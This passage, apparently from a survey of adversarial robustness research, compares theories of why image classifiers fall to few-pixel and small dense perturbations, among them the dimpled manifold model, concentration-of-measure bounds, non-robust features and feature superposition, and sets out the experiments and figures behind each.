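If there are 20 hyperplanes and the attacker changes one input, that input's 20 weights must have exactly the right signs. Finding one takes about a million inputs. If the attacker changes two inputs, different mixtures of the two produce up to 40 sign patterns. An image with 250 inputs has 31,125 pairs, which gives about 1.2 million patterns, slightly more than the number of cells. Because the patterns overlap, they covered about 35% of the cells in an experiment with random weights, compared with about 70% if they were independent. Coverage rises quickly towards 100% as the number of inputs grows past 250, so in an image with thousands of inputs, changing two is usually enough.

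A neural network is not a small set of hyperplanes, so Shamir and colleagues devised a different argument for it. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: it behaves as a linear function until one of its ReLUs switches on or off, and then as another linear function. For a network with ten classes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the image to attack and any image that the network assigns to the target class.
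2. Blend the first image gradually into the second, and record the path that the ten logits follow.
3. Return to the first image, choose ten of its inputs, and freeze all the others.
4. Find the local linear rule that turns changes in the ten inputs into changes in the ten logits, and invert it.
5. Use the inverted rule to move the ten inputs so that the logits follow the recorded path.
6. When a ReLU switches, work out the new rule and continue.

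If the algorithm reaches the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same logits as the target image but differs from the original in only ten inputs. The algorithm may have adjusted those inputs thousands of times, but L0 counts each one once.

The algorithm can get stuck if crossing the point where a ReLU switches changes the rule so that the logits' path leads straight back across it. Letting the search change one more input avoids this, so in theory targeted attacks need about one more input than there are classes. The steps could also keep shrinking and converge before reaching the goal. Shamir and colleagues could not prove that this never happens and relied on random restarts.

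They tested the prediction on an MNIST network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. They let only the 11 pixels, out of 784, that varied most across the training images change, and did up to 1,000 randomised runs. Many runs failed, but the successful ones got the network to classify a picture of a 7 as each of the other digits, using the same 11 pixels each time. In the example they print, the logits match those of a real 3 to two decimal places. No run succeeded when they let only 10 pixels change.

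This result confirms the theory, but only on one small network. Shamir and colleagues state that the theory doesn't apply directly to images because it lets inputs take any value from minus to plus infinity. Restricting pixels to valid brightness values matters a great deal for sparse attacks, as the failure of the clipped L1 version of DeepFool showed.

Their prediction about defences has the same problem. If only the number of classes and piecewise linearity matter, adversarial training should not remove sparse adversarial examples. Yet a CIFAR-10 network trained on sparse attacks kept 58.0% robust accuracy against the strongest attack when it could change 20 pixels, or 60 colour values. Sixty colour values is more than five times the predicted number, and the attack only had to cause some error rather than a chosen one. Better attacks will lower the robust accuracy, but on present evidence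 the limits on brightness protect many images that the theory predicts are vulnerable.

Piecewise linearity may not be essential either. Transformers such as XCiT contain smooth functions, yet few-pixel attacks work on them too.

The predicted number is also too high for ordinary attacks on undefended networks, because matching all ten logits is much harder than making one wrong logit exceed the correct one. An attack needs to change only about two pixels in the median CIFAR-10 image. The theory provides no way to identify those pixels.

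The theory doesn't cover small dense changes. Its main step works only because changing the same inputs repeatedly doesn't raise L0. Repeated changes do add to the Euclidean length, and Shamir and colleagues say that the argument fails for L2 or any other norm.

### A boundary that clings to the data

Random pixel values almost never produce an image that looks like a photograph. Researchers therefore often describe natural images as lying near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that training makes the decision boundary closely follow this surface.

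In a three-dimensional simulation, a network learned to separate clusters of red and blue dots on a horizontal sheet with space above and below it. Its decision boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. An adversary can therefore change a dot's classification by moving it a tiny distance up or down, without moving it across the sheet to a cluster of the other colour.

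Shamir and colleagues describe two phases of training. In a fast "clinging" phase, corrections at misclassified examples pull the boundary towards the sheet of natural images. A slower "dimpling" phase then pushes it to the correct side of each example. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, and this steepness leaves every image close to the boundary. In their model, adversarial changes mostly point away from natural images, which explains why they look like noise rather than like the target class.

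On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to a ResNet-50's decision boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. That fits the two phases, although the boundary was already close before training began.

For a more direct test, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. They then compared adversarial changes with their components along the surface, and ran attacks that had to stay on it. The baseline for both measurements is the square-root rule for random subspaces. A surface with $k$ dimensions in a space of $n$ should give a ratio of about $\sqrt{n/k}$ even if the network's decisions are unrelated to the surface.

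| Dataset | Image values | Surface dimensions | Ratio expected by chance | Length of attack ÷ length of its part along the surface | Distance when confined to the surface ÷ unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The attacks are nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so is almost any direction in a space with this many dimensions. Only the attacks on the CIFAR-10 network were closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. The MNIST attacks pointed along the surface about twice as much as random directions would, which Shamir and colleagues attribute to MNIST being simple enough for a linear classifier.

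They also report that the part of the attack along the surface produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the attack's total effect on the logits for the three datasets. A randomly oriented gradient would give about 2%, 4% and 2%. These measurements are compatible with the dimpled model, but they don't favour it much over a boundary that is close in a random direction.

The autoencoder is a further weakness. For CIFAR-10, the average unrestricted attack had a length of about 0.30, but the reconstructed images differed from the originals by an average of 7.88, or about 0.55 if calculated from the paper's mean squared error. Either way, the approximate surface is further from the image than the adversarial example is. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet autoencoders also covered only two classes each.

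The pictures are better evidence. Attacks confined to the surface made changes a person could interpret, such as shortening a plane's wings and colouring it like a bird, while the changes made by unrestricted attacks looked like noise around the object. So the surface seems to contain the directions in which visible content varies, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, quickly criticized the model in a June 2021 video catalogued by Let's Play Index. He proposed a "Stretchy Feature Model" instead and provided replication code. The abstract under review presented perpendicularity as the main claim. A later version of the paper puts the two phases of training first and moves the perpendicularity measurements to an appendix, which is the source of the chance ratios used above.

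Another objection is that some adversarial examples do lie on the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness*, found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold but that attacks can also succeed within it, and they regard these on-manifold successes as ordinary failures to generalise. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) examines how much of a network's poor performance under attack comes from such cases. The dimpled model is compatible with them, because it requires only that the shortest route to the boundary leads off the manifold.

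*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation for the nearby boundary, that training hasn't finished. Images vary a lot along the manifold and very little in other directions, and gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the data vary little. In a linear model with squared loss, for example, 100 steps of gradient descent at a rate of 0.5 practically eliminate the error in a direction with variance 1, but leave 61% of it in a direction with variance 0.01. If the classes overlap along the manifold, a robust classifier needs the directions that gradient descent learns slowly.

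Unlike the dimpled model, this account predicts that training for longer, or with methods that correct for the difference in speed, should move the boundary away. Haldar and colleagues found that both improved robustness significantly without adversarial training, though batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal signals, suppressed the gain.

Both accounts concern small dense changes, and Shamir and colleagues measure changes by Euclidean length throughout their main experiments. A single off-colour pixel also moves an image off the manifold, so a boundary that stays close to the manifold may well help a one-pixel attack. But at the distance of 0.30 they measured on CIFAR-10, one pixel would have to account for 17% of the gradient's length for a change to that pixel alone to reach a flat boundary. The dimpled model does not imply that such a pixel exists.

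### Regions too large to keep away from

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a different kind of geometric argument, which uses no facts about training. It proves limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, whatever the shape of its regions. The proof relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a region fills half of a high-dimensional cube, then adding all the points within a short distance of it produces a region that fills nearly the whole cube.

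Now take a class whose region covers at most half the cube. The other classes cover the rest, so almost every point in the cube is close to one of them. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong or that an adversarial example exists within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For changes to at most $\epsilon$ of the image's $n$ values, it is at least

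$$1 - 2U_c\,e^{-\epsilon^2/n}.$$

$U_c$ is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly, like random noise, and grows as they become more concentrated.

If $U_c$ is 1, a Euclidean change of 1 is enough for at least 99.97% of images, however many pixels they have. For sparse changes to a CIFAR-10-sized image, the guarantee covers half of the images at 66 changed values and 99% at 128. The required number of changed values grows with the square root of the image's size, as it does in the additive account. Real sparse attacks need far fewer changes, which is consistent with the guarantee but shows that it is loose.

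The formula guarantees almost nothing for small L-infinity changes. This is not a flaw in the proof, because the volumes of the decision regions can't determine which of the two attacks works. Two classifiers that each divide the cube in half illustrate this. The first checks whether a single pixel value exceeds 0.5. On random noise, most images are safe from a dense change of 8/255, because that value is usually further than that from 0.5, but changing the value freely always works. The second classifier decides by the average brightness of all 3,072 values. On the same noise, a dense shift of 1.3 brightness steps flips a typical image, but an attacker who makes full-size changes needs to change about 16 values.

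The larger difficulty is that photographs are nothing like evenly spread noise. Even under the mild restriction that a class occupies half the range of every pixel value, $U_c$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the sparse theorem would guarantee nothing unless the attacker could change at least 2,558 of the 3,072 values. If images lie exactly on a manifold, $U_c$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can add a little random noise to spread the images off the manifold, then apply the theorem to the result. That makes the density finite, but still enormous.

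Their own experiments suggest that dimension is not the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block, and proved that the Euclidean change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's side length, so larger digits are in principle no harder to defend. Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became much more vulnerable on the larger digits, while adversarially trained networks grew more robust with size, as the theorem allows. The ordinary networks' weakness therefore came from training, which agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

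Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged MNIST images with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same number of values per image (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 images being less crowded together, meaning a smaller $U_c$, although nobody can measure $U_c$ for real photographs.

In their 2019 paper on Hamming distance, Shamir and colleagues objected that natural images could all lie deep inside their class's region even if most of the region is near its edge, because the region also contains countless meaningless inputs that the network gives the same label. They added that these theorems explain how an image can reach some other class, but not how it can reach any class the attacker chooses. Later work has moved from arbitrary classifiers to specific networks. *Existence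 of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies a concentration argument to convolutional networks with random weights.

Concentration results are the only geometric theory here with explicit theorems for both sparse and Euclidean changes. They would explain why classifiers are vulnerable to both if natural images were spread out enough, but natural images probably aren't.

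### Measuring the regions of real networks

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the decision regions of trained networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a chosen class. They then collected many such images and estimated how many dimensions the images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10 by the same measure.

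They argue that a region with so many dimensions comes close to every point in the cube. In a toy model with randomly placed ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has full dimension. The account therefore predicts that robust networks have regions with fewer dimensions. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, of which the most robust had regions with about 250 dimensions. Searches that started from noise even produced a few recognisable animals in their lowest-dimensional classes.

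The correlation is striking, but it doesn't establish that dimension causes vulnerability, partly because the two measurements are not independent. If a class's region lies very close to every noise image, the search stops almost where it began, and the collected images vary in nearly every dimension because the noise did. The toy model is also far from the scale of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, more than 20 times the 0.30 that the dimpled-manifold experiments found for CIFAR-10.

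Salvatore and colleagues compare the dimension of decision regions with robustness to L-infinity changes of 8/255. Dimension alone would be a poor guide to sparse attacks. The single-value classifier and the average-brightness classifier both have regions of the full 3,072 dimensions, yet changing one value always fools the first, while fooling the second typically takes about 16 changed values.

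## Fragile and overlapping features as a common explanation

Geometric accounts mostly don't explain why training puts the decision boundary so close to ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to the training data. They argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the correct label but can be reversed by a tiny change, and that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. On this view, a network fooled by an adversarial example is working as trained. It is responding to evidence that predicts the label in ordinary photographs but that the attacker has faked.

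### Useful but easily altered

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $f$ is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the most harmful change available:

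$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to image $x$. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a useful non-robust feature. For example, if a feature's agreement with the label averages 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness, so the network learns both robust and non-robust features.

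By definition, whether a feature is fragile or robust depends on $\Delta$. The average-brightness classifier described earlier relies on a feature that is fragile under small dense changes, and the single-value classifier relies on one that is fragile when one pixel can change freely. So both attacks can exploit fragile features even if they have no feature in common.

### Learning from wrong labels

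To show that these patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class, even though it still looks like the original.
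5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unmodified images with correct labels.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
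| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The lower figures in the last row are more impressive because a network that learned from the visible content would score close to zero there. Under a fixed rule, every picture that visibly shows a dog might be labeled "horse", so such a network would call the test dogs horses. The networks did much better than that, so they must have learned a good deal from the faint changes, which pointed to the right class.

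The fixed rule also addresses the objection that, in the random version, an attack could slightly strengthen the visible signs of the target class and a network might learn from those. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. Under the fixed rule, visible features lower test accuracy.

If the fragile patterns come from the data, networks of different designs should learn similar ones, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on images altered using a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

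They also ran the experiment in reverse. They adjusted unrelated images until each one produced the same activity as a training image in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network used. An ordinary network trained on them became partly robust. In Crawford and colleagues' version, this network had 42.2% accuracy under a targeted dense attack of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs.

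The protection disappeared at larger budgets. At 8/255 the network kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network that had supplied the features kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that fragile features had returned. They attribute this to robust features being partly built from fragile ones, which lets a network learn the fragile parts from images that were meant to exclude them. Filtering the data therefore cannot replace adversarial training.

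### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples contain no pattern that another network can learn. Preetum Nakkiran showed this with an attack that had to fool one network without changing the answers of several identically trained networks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such images, the new networks scored 11.3% with random target classes and 7.8% with the fixed rule, both close to guessing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that fragile features are enough to make networks vulnerable, but not that these features are the only cause.

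Crawford and colleagues call these examples adversarial bugs and measured how common they are in ordinary attacks. For each successful attack on a network, they checked how much the same change affected the combined output of four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights. A score of 0 means the other networks hardly responded, and a score of 1 means they responded as strongly as they would to a real image of the target class.

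For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful dense attacks that scored below 0.10 fell from 39.6% at a budget of 3/255 to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common when the attacker has barely enough budget to succeed, and almost absent at 8/255, the budget most researchers use. For an adversarially trained network, the share fell in the same way but at much larger budgets, from 36.6% at 8/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

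Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images that they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial images kept the target label 95.1% of the time, but those designed not to affect other networks kept it 3.9% of the time, and most went back to their true label.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly, removed many of the bugs. At 3/255 it cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 39.6% to 16.2%. But it left the fragile features as fragile as before. With or without the method, manipulating them took an average dense change of 0.013 per value, or about three brightness steps, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. So dense attacks alone exploit at least two weaknesses, since a training method can reduce one without reducing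 the other.

All of these measurements come from L-infinity attacks, but the score would work just as well for one-pixel attacks. A one-pixel attack that fooled only the network it was made for, and stopped working when the image was flipped or cropped, would look like a bug. If it affected the other networks too, it would probably be exploiting a pattern in the data.

A smaller dispute is whether non-robust features are incomprehensible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the changes found for many networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog. When isolated, these shapes misled classifiers more than the rest of the changes did, although they covered a smaller area and had a smaller vector norm. This suggests that part of the apparent noise in a dense attack is specific to one network and hides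 a pattern that many networks share.

### Whether a few pixels can carry a class pattern

The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues used changes limited by Euclidean length. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the idea to few-pixel changes by studying a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has one hidden layer, two classes, and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another as lists of numbers. After long training, the network labels a new image $z$ by the sign of

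$$\sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\, \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where $x_n$ is a training image, $y_n$ is its label, $\lambda_n$ is a positive weight, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

The boundary is flat, and its gradient is $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, a weighted sum of the images in one class minus a weighted sum of those in the other. This gradient is a kind of template for the difference between the classes. An attacker limited by the Euclidean length of the change adds a faint copy of the whole template. An attacker who can change only a few pixels would do best to change those where the template is strongest, and so adds a fragment of it. In this model, the two attacks exploit the same evidence.

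The model also explains why a network can learn from wrong labels. If the labels are random, the images' own contributions largely cancel out, while every added change pushes toward the template for its label. For a test image weakly related to all $N$ training images, the template's advantage grows with $\sqrt N$.

The condition on the training images is that the cosine of the angle between any two of them is at most $1/(3N)$, or 1/150,000 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. No set of 50,000 CIFAR-sized images can meet this condition, because each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and any 50,000 such lists include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.017 in absolute value. A later proof, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, holds for any data distribution but requires a very wide network.

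Neither proof covers deep networks, where the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full pixel change. An experimenter could repeat the relabelling test with a few-pixel attack on a deep network. If the test succeeded, that would be strong evidence that the altered pixels contain class patterns. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the new network might just learn to detect odd-coloured dots, which the test images don't contain.

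### One strong input and many weak ones

In the task Tramèr and Boneh used to prove their trade-off, the two attacks exploit entirely separate features. The two labels are equally likely. The strong input $x_0$ equals the label $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The $d$ weak inputs are normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$.

If $d=100$, $\alpha=2$ and $p_0=0.95$, then $\eta=0.2$, and a single weak input has the same sign as the label only 57.9% of the time. But for the label +1, the sum of all 100 weak inputs has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

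The dense attack shifts every weak input by $2\eta$, or 0.4, away from the label. This is less than half of each input's random variation, but it moves the mean of the sum from 20 to −20, and the sum then gives the right label only 2.3% of the time. The same shift doesn't change the sign of the strong input, which only moves from 1 to 0.6. The sparse attack changes only the strong input, by 2, which turns 1 into −1 or −1 into 1.

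The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers. The last one uses the sign of $2.94\,x_0 + 0.4\sum_i x_i$, which is the statistically best way to combine all the inputs on unattacked data.

| Classifier | No attack | Weak inputs shifted by 0.4 | Strong input reversed | Average error under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 50% |
| Sum of weak inputs | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 50% |
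| Best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 50% |

The average error is the same in every row because some attacked inputs with one label are statistically identical to attacked inputs with the other:

| Input | Strong input is distributed as for | Weak inputs are distributed as for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label +1 after the dense attack | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Label −1 after the sparse attack | +1 | −1 | −1 |

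A classifier can't tell these two cases apart. If it answers +1 to a share $a$ of such inputs, it is right on a share $a$ of the first group and $1-a$ of the second. The remaining two cases, label −1 after the dense attack and label +1 after the sparse one, match each other in the same way. If the classifier answers +1 to a share $b$ of those, it is right on $1-b$ and $b$ of them. Its average accuracy over all four cases is

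$$\tfrac14\big[a + (1-a) + (1-b) + b\big] = \tfrac12.$$

An attacker who chooses the most harmful change within each budget does at least as much damage as these two fixed attacks, so the average error is at least one half for every classifier. Tramèr and Boneh state the theorem for changes of L1 size 2, but the sparse attack in their proof changes only one input. The bound therefore also holds for an attacker who may set one input to any valid value, as long as −1 and 1 are both valid.

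Tramèr and Boneh call such a pair of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations, and conclude that resisting each "requires fundamentally different features". But the conflict depends on how far the dense attack can shift each input. If it could shift each weak input by only 0.1, the sum of the weak inputs would still give the right answer 84.1% of the time. That sum ignores the strong input, so its average error under the two attacks would be about 9%. Photographs are also less extreme than the theorem's task, since Tramèr and Boneh could train CIFAR-10 networks with considerable resistance to both L1 and L-infinity changes.

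One classifier can also have both weaknesses. If $p_0$ were 0.9997, the best combination would be the sign of $8\,x_0 + 0.4\sum_i x_i$. Either attack would then reduce the classifier's accuracy from nearly 100% to about 50%.

In this case the two attacks also succeed on practically the same examples. The dense attack lowers the classifier's score for the correct label by $0.4\times100\times0.4=16$, and reversing the strong input lowers it by $2\times8=16$, so both fool the classifier whenever the original score was below 16. Yet they change none of the same inputs. Even if two attacks fooled a classifier on exactly the same images, that would therefore be weak evidence that they exploit a shared feature, and the two attacks in Kotyan and Vargas's comparison overlapped less than that.

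### Features that share directions

A network can also be vulnerable because of how it stores features internally, even if the features themselves are sound. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that represent each feature as a direction in a layer's activity. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the activity of the layer is

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

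A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. It can store more than $n$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. With directions of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the false signal that other active features add to the reading.

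*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, the activity is $a_1-a_2$. A ReLU can read the first feature, and a ReLU on the negated activity can read the second. Both readings are correct whenever only one feature is active, so they become nearly perfect on average as the features become rarer. Even then, the best linear reading misses at least half of each feature's variation.

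Elhage and colleagues saw this overlap emerge when they trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

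In a pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. One active feature of strength 1 therefore gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31, which the network can remove by subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, the false reading is 0.62, and half of it remains after the subtraction. This combination is rare in the training data, but an attacker can produce it.

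Larger layers have smaller overlaps but many more of them. Suppose a target feature overlaps with 100 others, each with a cosine of 0.1. Raising all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target's reading, even though the target is absent. Raising one of them by 1.0 adds only 0.1. So interference helps an attacker who makes many small changes more than one who makes a single large change, at least when each input controls one feature. But a pixel usually influences many units, so changing one pixel might activate many overlapping features.

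### Testing whether overlap causes vulnerability

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features were active. They limited the attack's changes to 10% of the input's average Euclidean length and measured its success by how much reconstruction error increased. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs.

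Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained network as in the ordinary one. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter too.

Nobody can count the features in a full-sized network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. These autoencoders are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. They rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. A PGD attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack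 raised it only to 128.

The ResNet-18 results are compatible with superposition as a cause, but also with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training might make a network drop fragile features, which would also reduce superposition because the network would have fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not directly change superposition in a full-sized network and observe the effect on robustness.

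Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network must compress this evidence into a layer of only $m$ units before choosing a class. Because the correct class is always known, they could discard any attack that changed it.

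For an attack that pushes an input from class $j$ to class $k$, they proved that the best change of a given Euclidean length is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights into the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The values that change most are those whose directions overlap most with the difference between the classes, including evidence for classes not involved in the attack.

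The changes PGD found closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, compared with 0 for random directions. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because for any linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, with or without superposition. The match confirms that PGD followed the gradient, and superposition affected the result only through the overlaps that shaped that gradient.

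Removing the overlap gives a better test. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With the layer's size fixed, adding classes steadily reduced robust accuracy. When the experimenters forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

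The same task also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. With unrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33%. Correlating all of them in a ring, so that neighbouring classes were often active together, produced nearly identical arrangements and a transfer rate of 98%.

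Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers (which process an image as a set of patches) that had a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used gradients to estimate how the pixel changes affected each class's logit. They compared these effects with the pattern predicted by the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes because the attack determines their signs. The table shows the average correlation for a budget of 2/255.

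| Dataset | Units equal to 20% of classes | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An attack meant to turn a truck into a car, for instance, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". This effect doesn't require a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without a narrow layer, using increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty reduced the network's effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

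These correlations describe how an attack affects other classes, not how easily it succeeds. Some of the trend may result from the number of dimensions. With only two units, there are few directions that move away from one class and towards another, so the effects on the remaining classes must follow the overlaps fairly closely. The CIFAR-10 transformer with two units was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for ten units, though ResNet-50 networks showed the same growth in overlap with less loss of accuracy.

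The last column of the table shows a limit of the theory. Attacks still succeeded on transformers with as many units as classes, whereas in the artificial task they had stopped working. Overlap between class directions in the final layer therefore can't fully explain why these networks are vulnerable. The attacks may exploit overlaps in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

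### What a few-pixel test would have to show

Stevinson and colleagues used only L2 and L-infinity attacks, and Gorton and Lewis limited their toy-model attacks by L2 size. To test whether the explanation extends to few-pixel attacks, an experimenter would have to attack the same images with few-pixel and all-pixel changes, aim both at the same wrong classes, and check whether the side effects on other classes match the same pattern of feature overlaps.

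To apply this test to a few-pixel attack, the experimenter would have to run the network on the altered image and record the true change in every logit. Stevinson and colleagues instead estimated the side effects by multiplying the change in the image by the gradient, which is reasonable for a shift of two brightness steps but unreliable for a full pixel change.

A match would still not show that overlap makes few-pixel attacks possible, because any successful attack has to reach the output through the same final layer. An experiment could settle this by reducing the overlap while holding accuracy and the number of stored features constant, for example by widening a layer. If overlap is a shared cause, both attacks should then need larger budgets. If only the all-pixel attack became harder, the few-pixel attack would depend on something else, such as a single feature that one pixel can activate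 strongly.

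## What the two perturbations do inside the network

Vargas and Su took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the activity in every layer before and after one-pixel attacks on the input images. They called the result a propagation map.

Each convolutional layer has many filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly it responded at each position. At position $(a,b)$ in layer $i$, the two versions of the propagation map are

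$$PM^{\max}_i(a,b)=\max_k\big|F_{i,k}(a,b)-F'_{i,k}(a,b)\big|,\qquad PM^{\text{avg}}_i(a,b)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_k\big|F_{i,k}(a,b)-F'_{i,k}(a,b)\big|.$$

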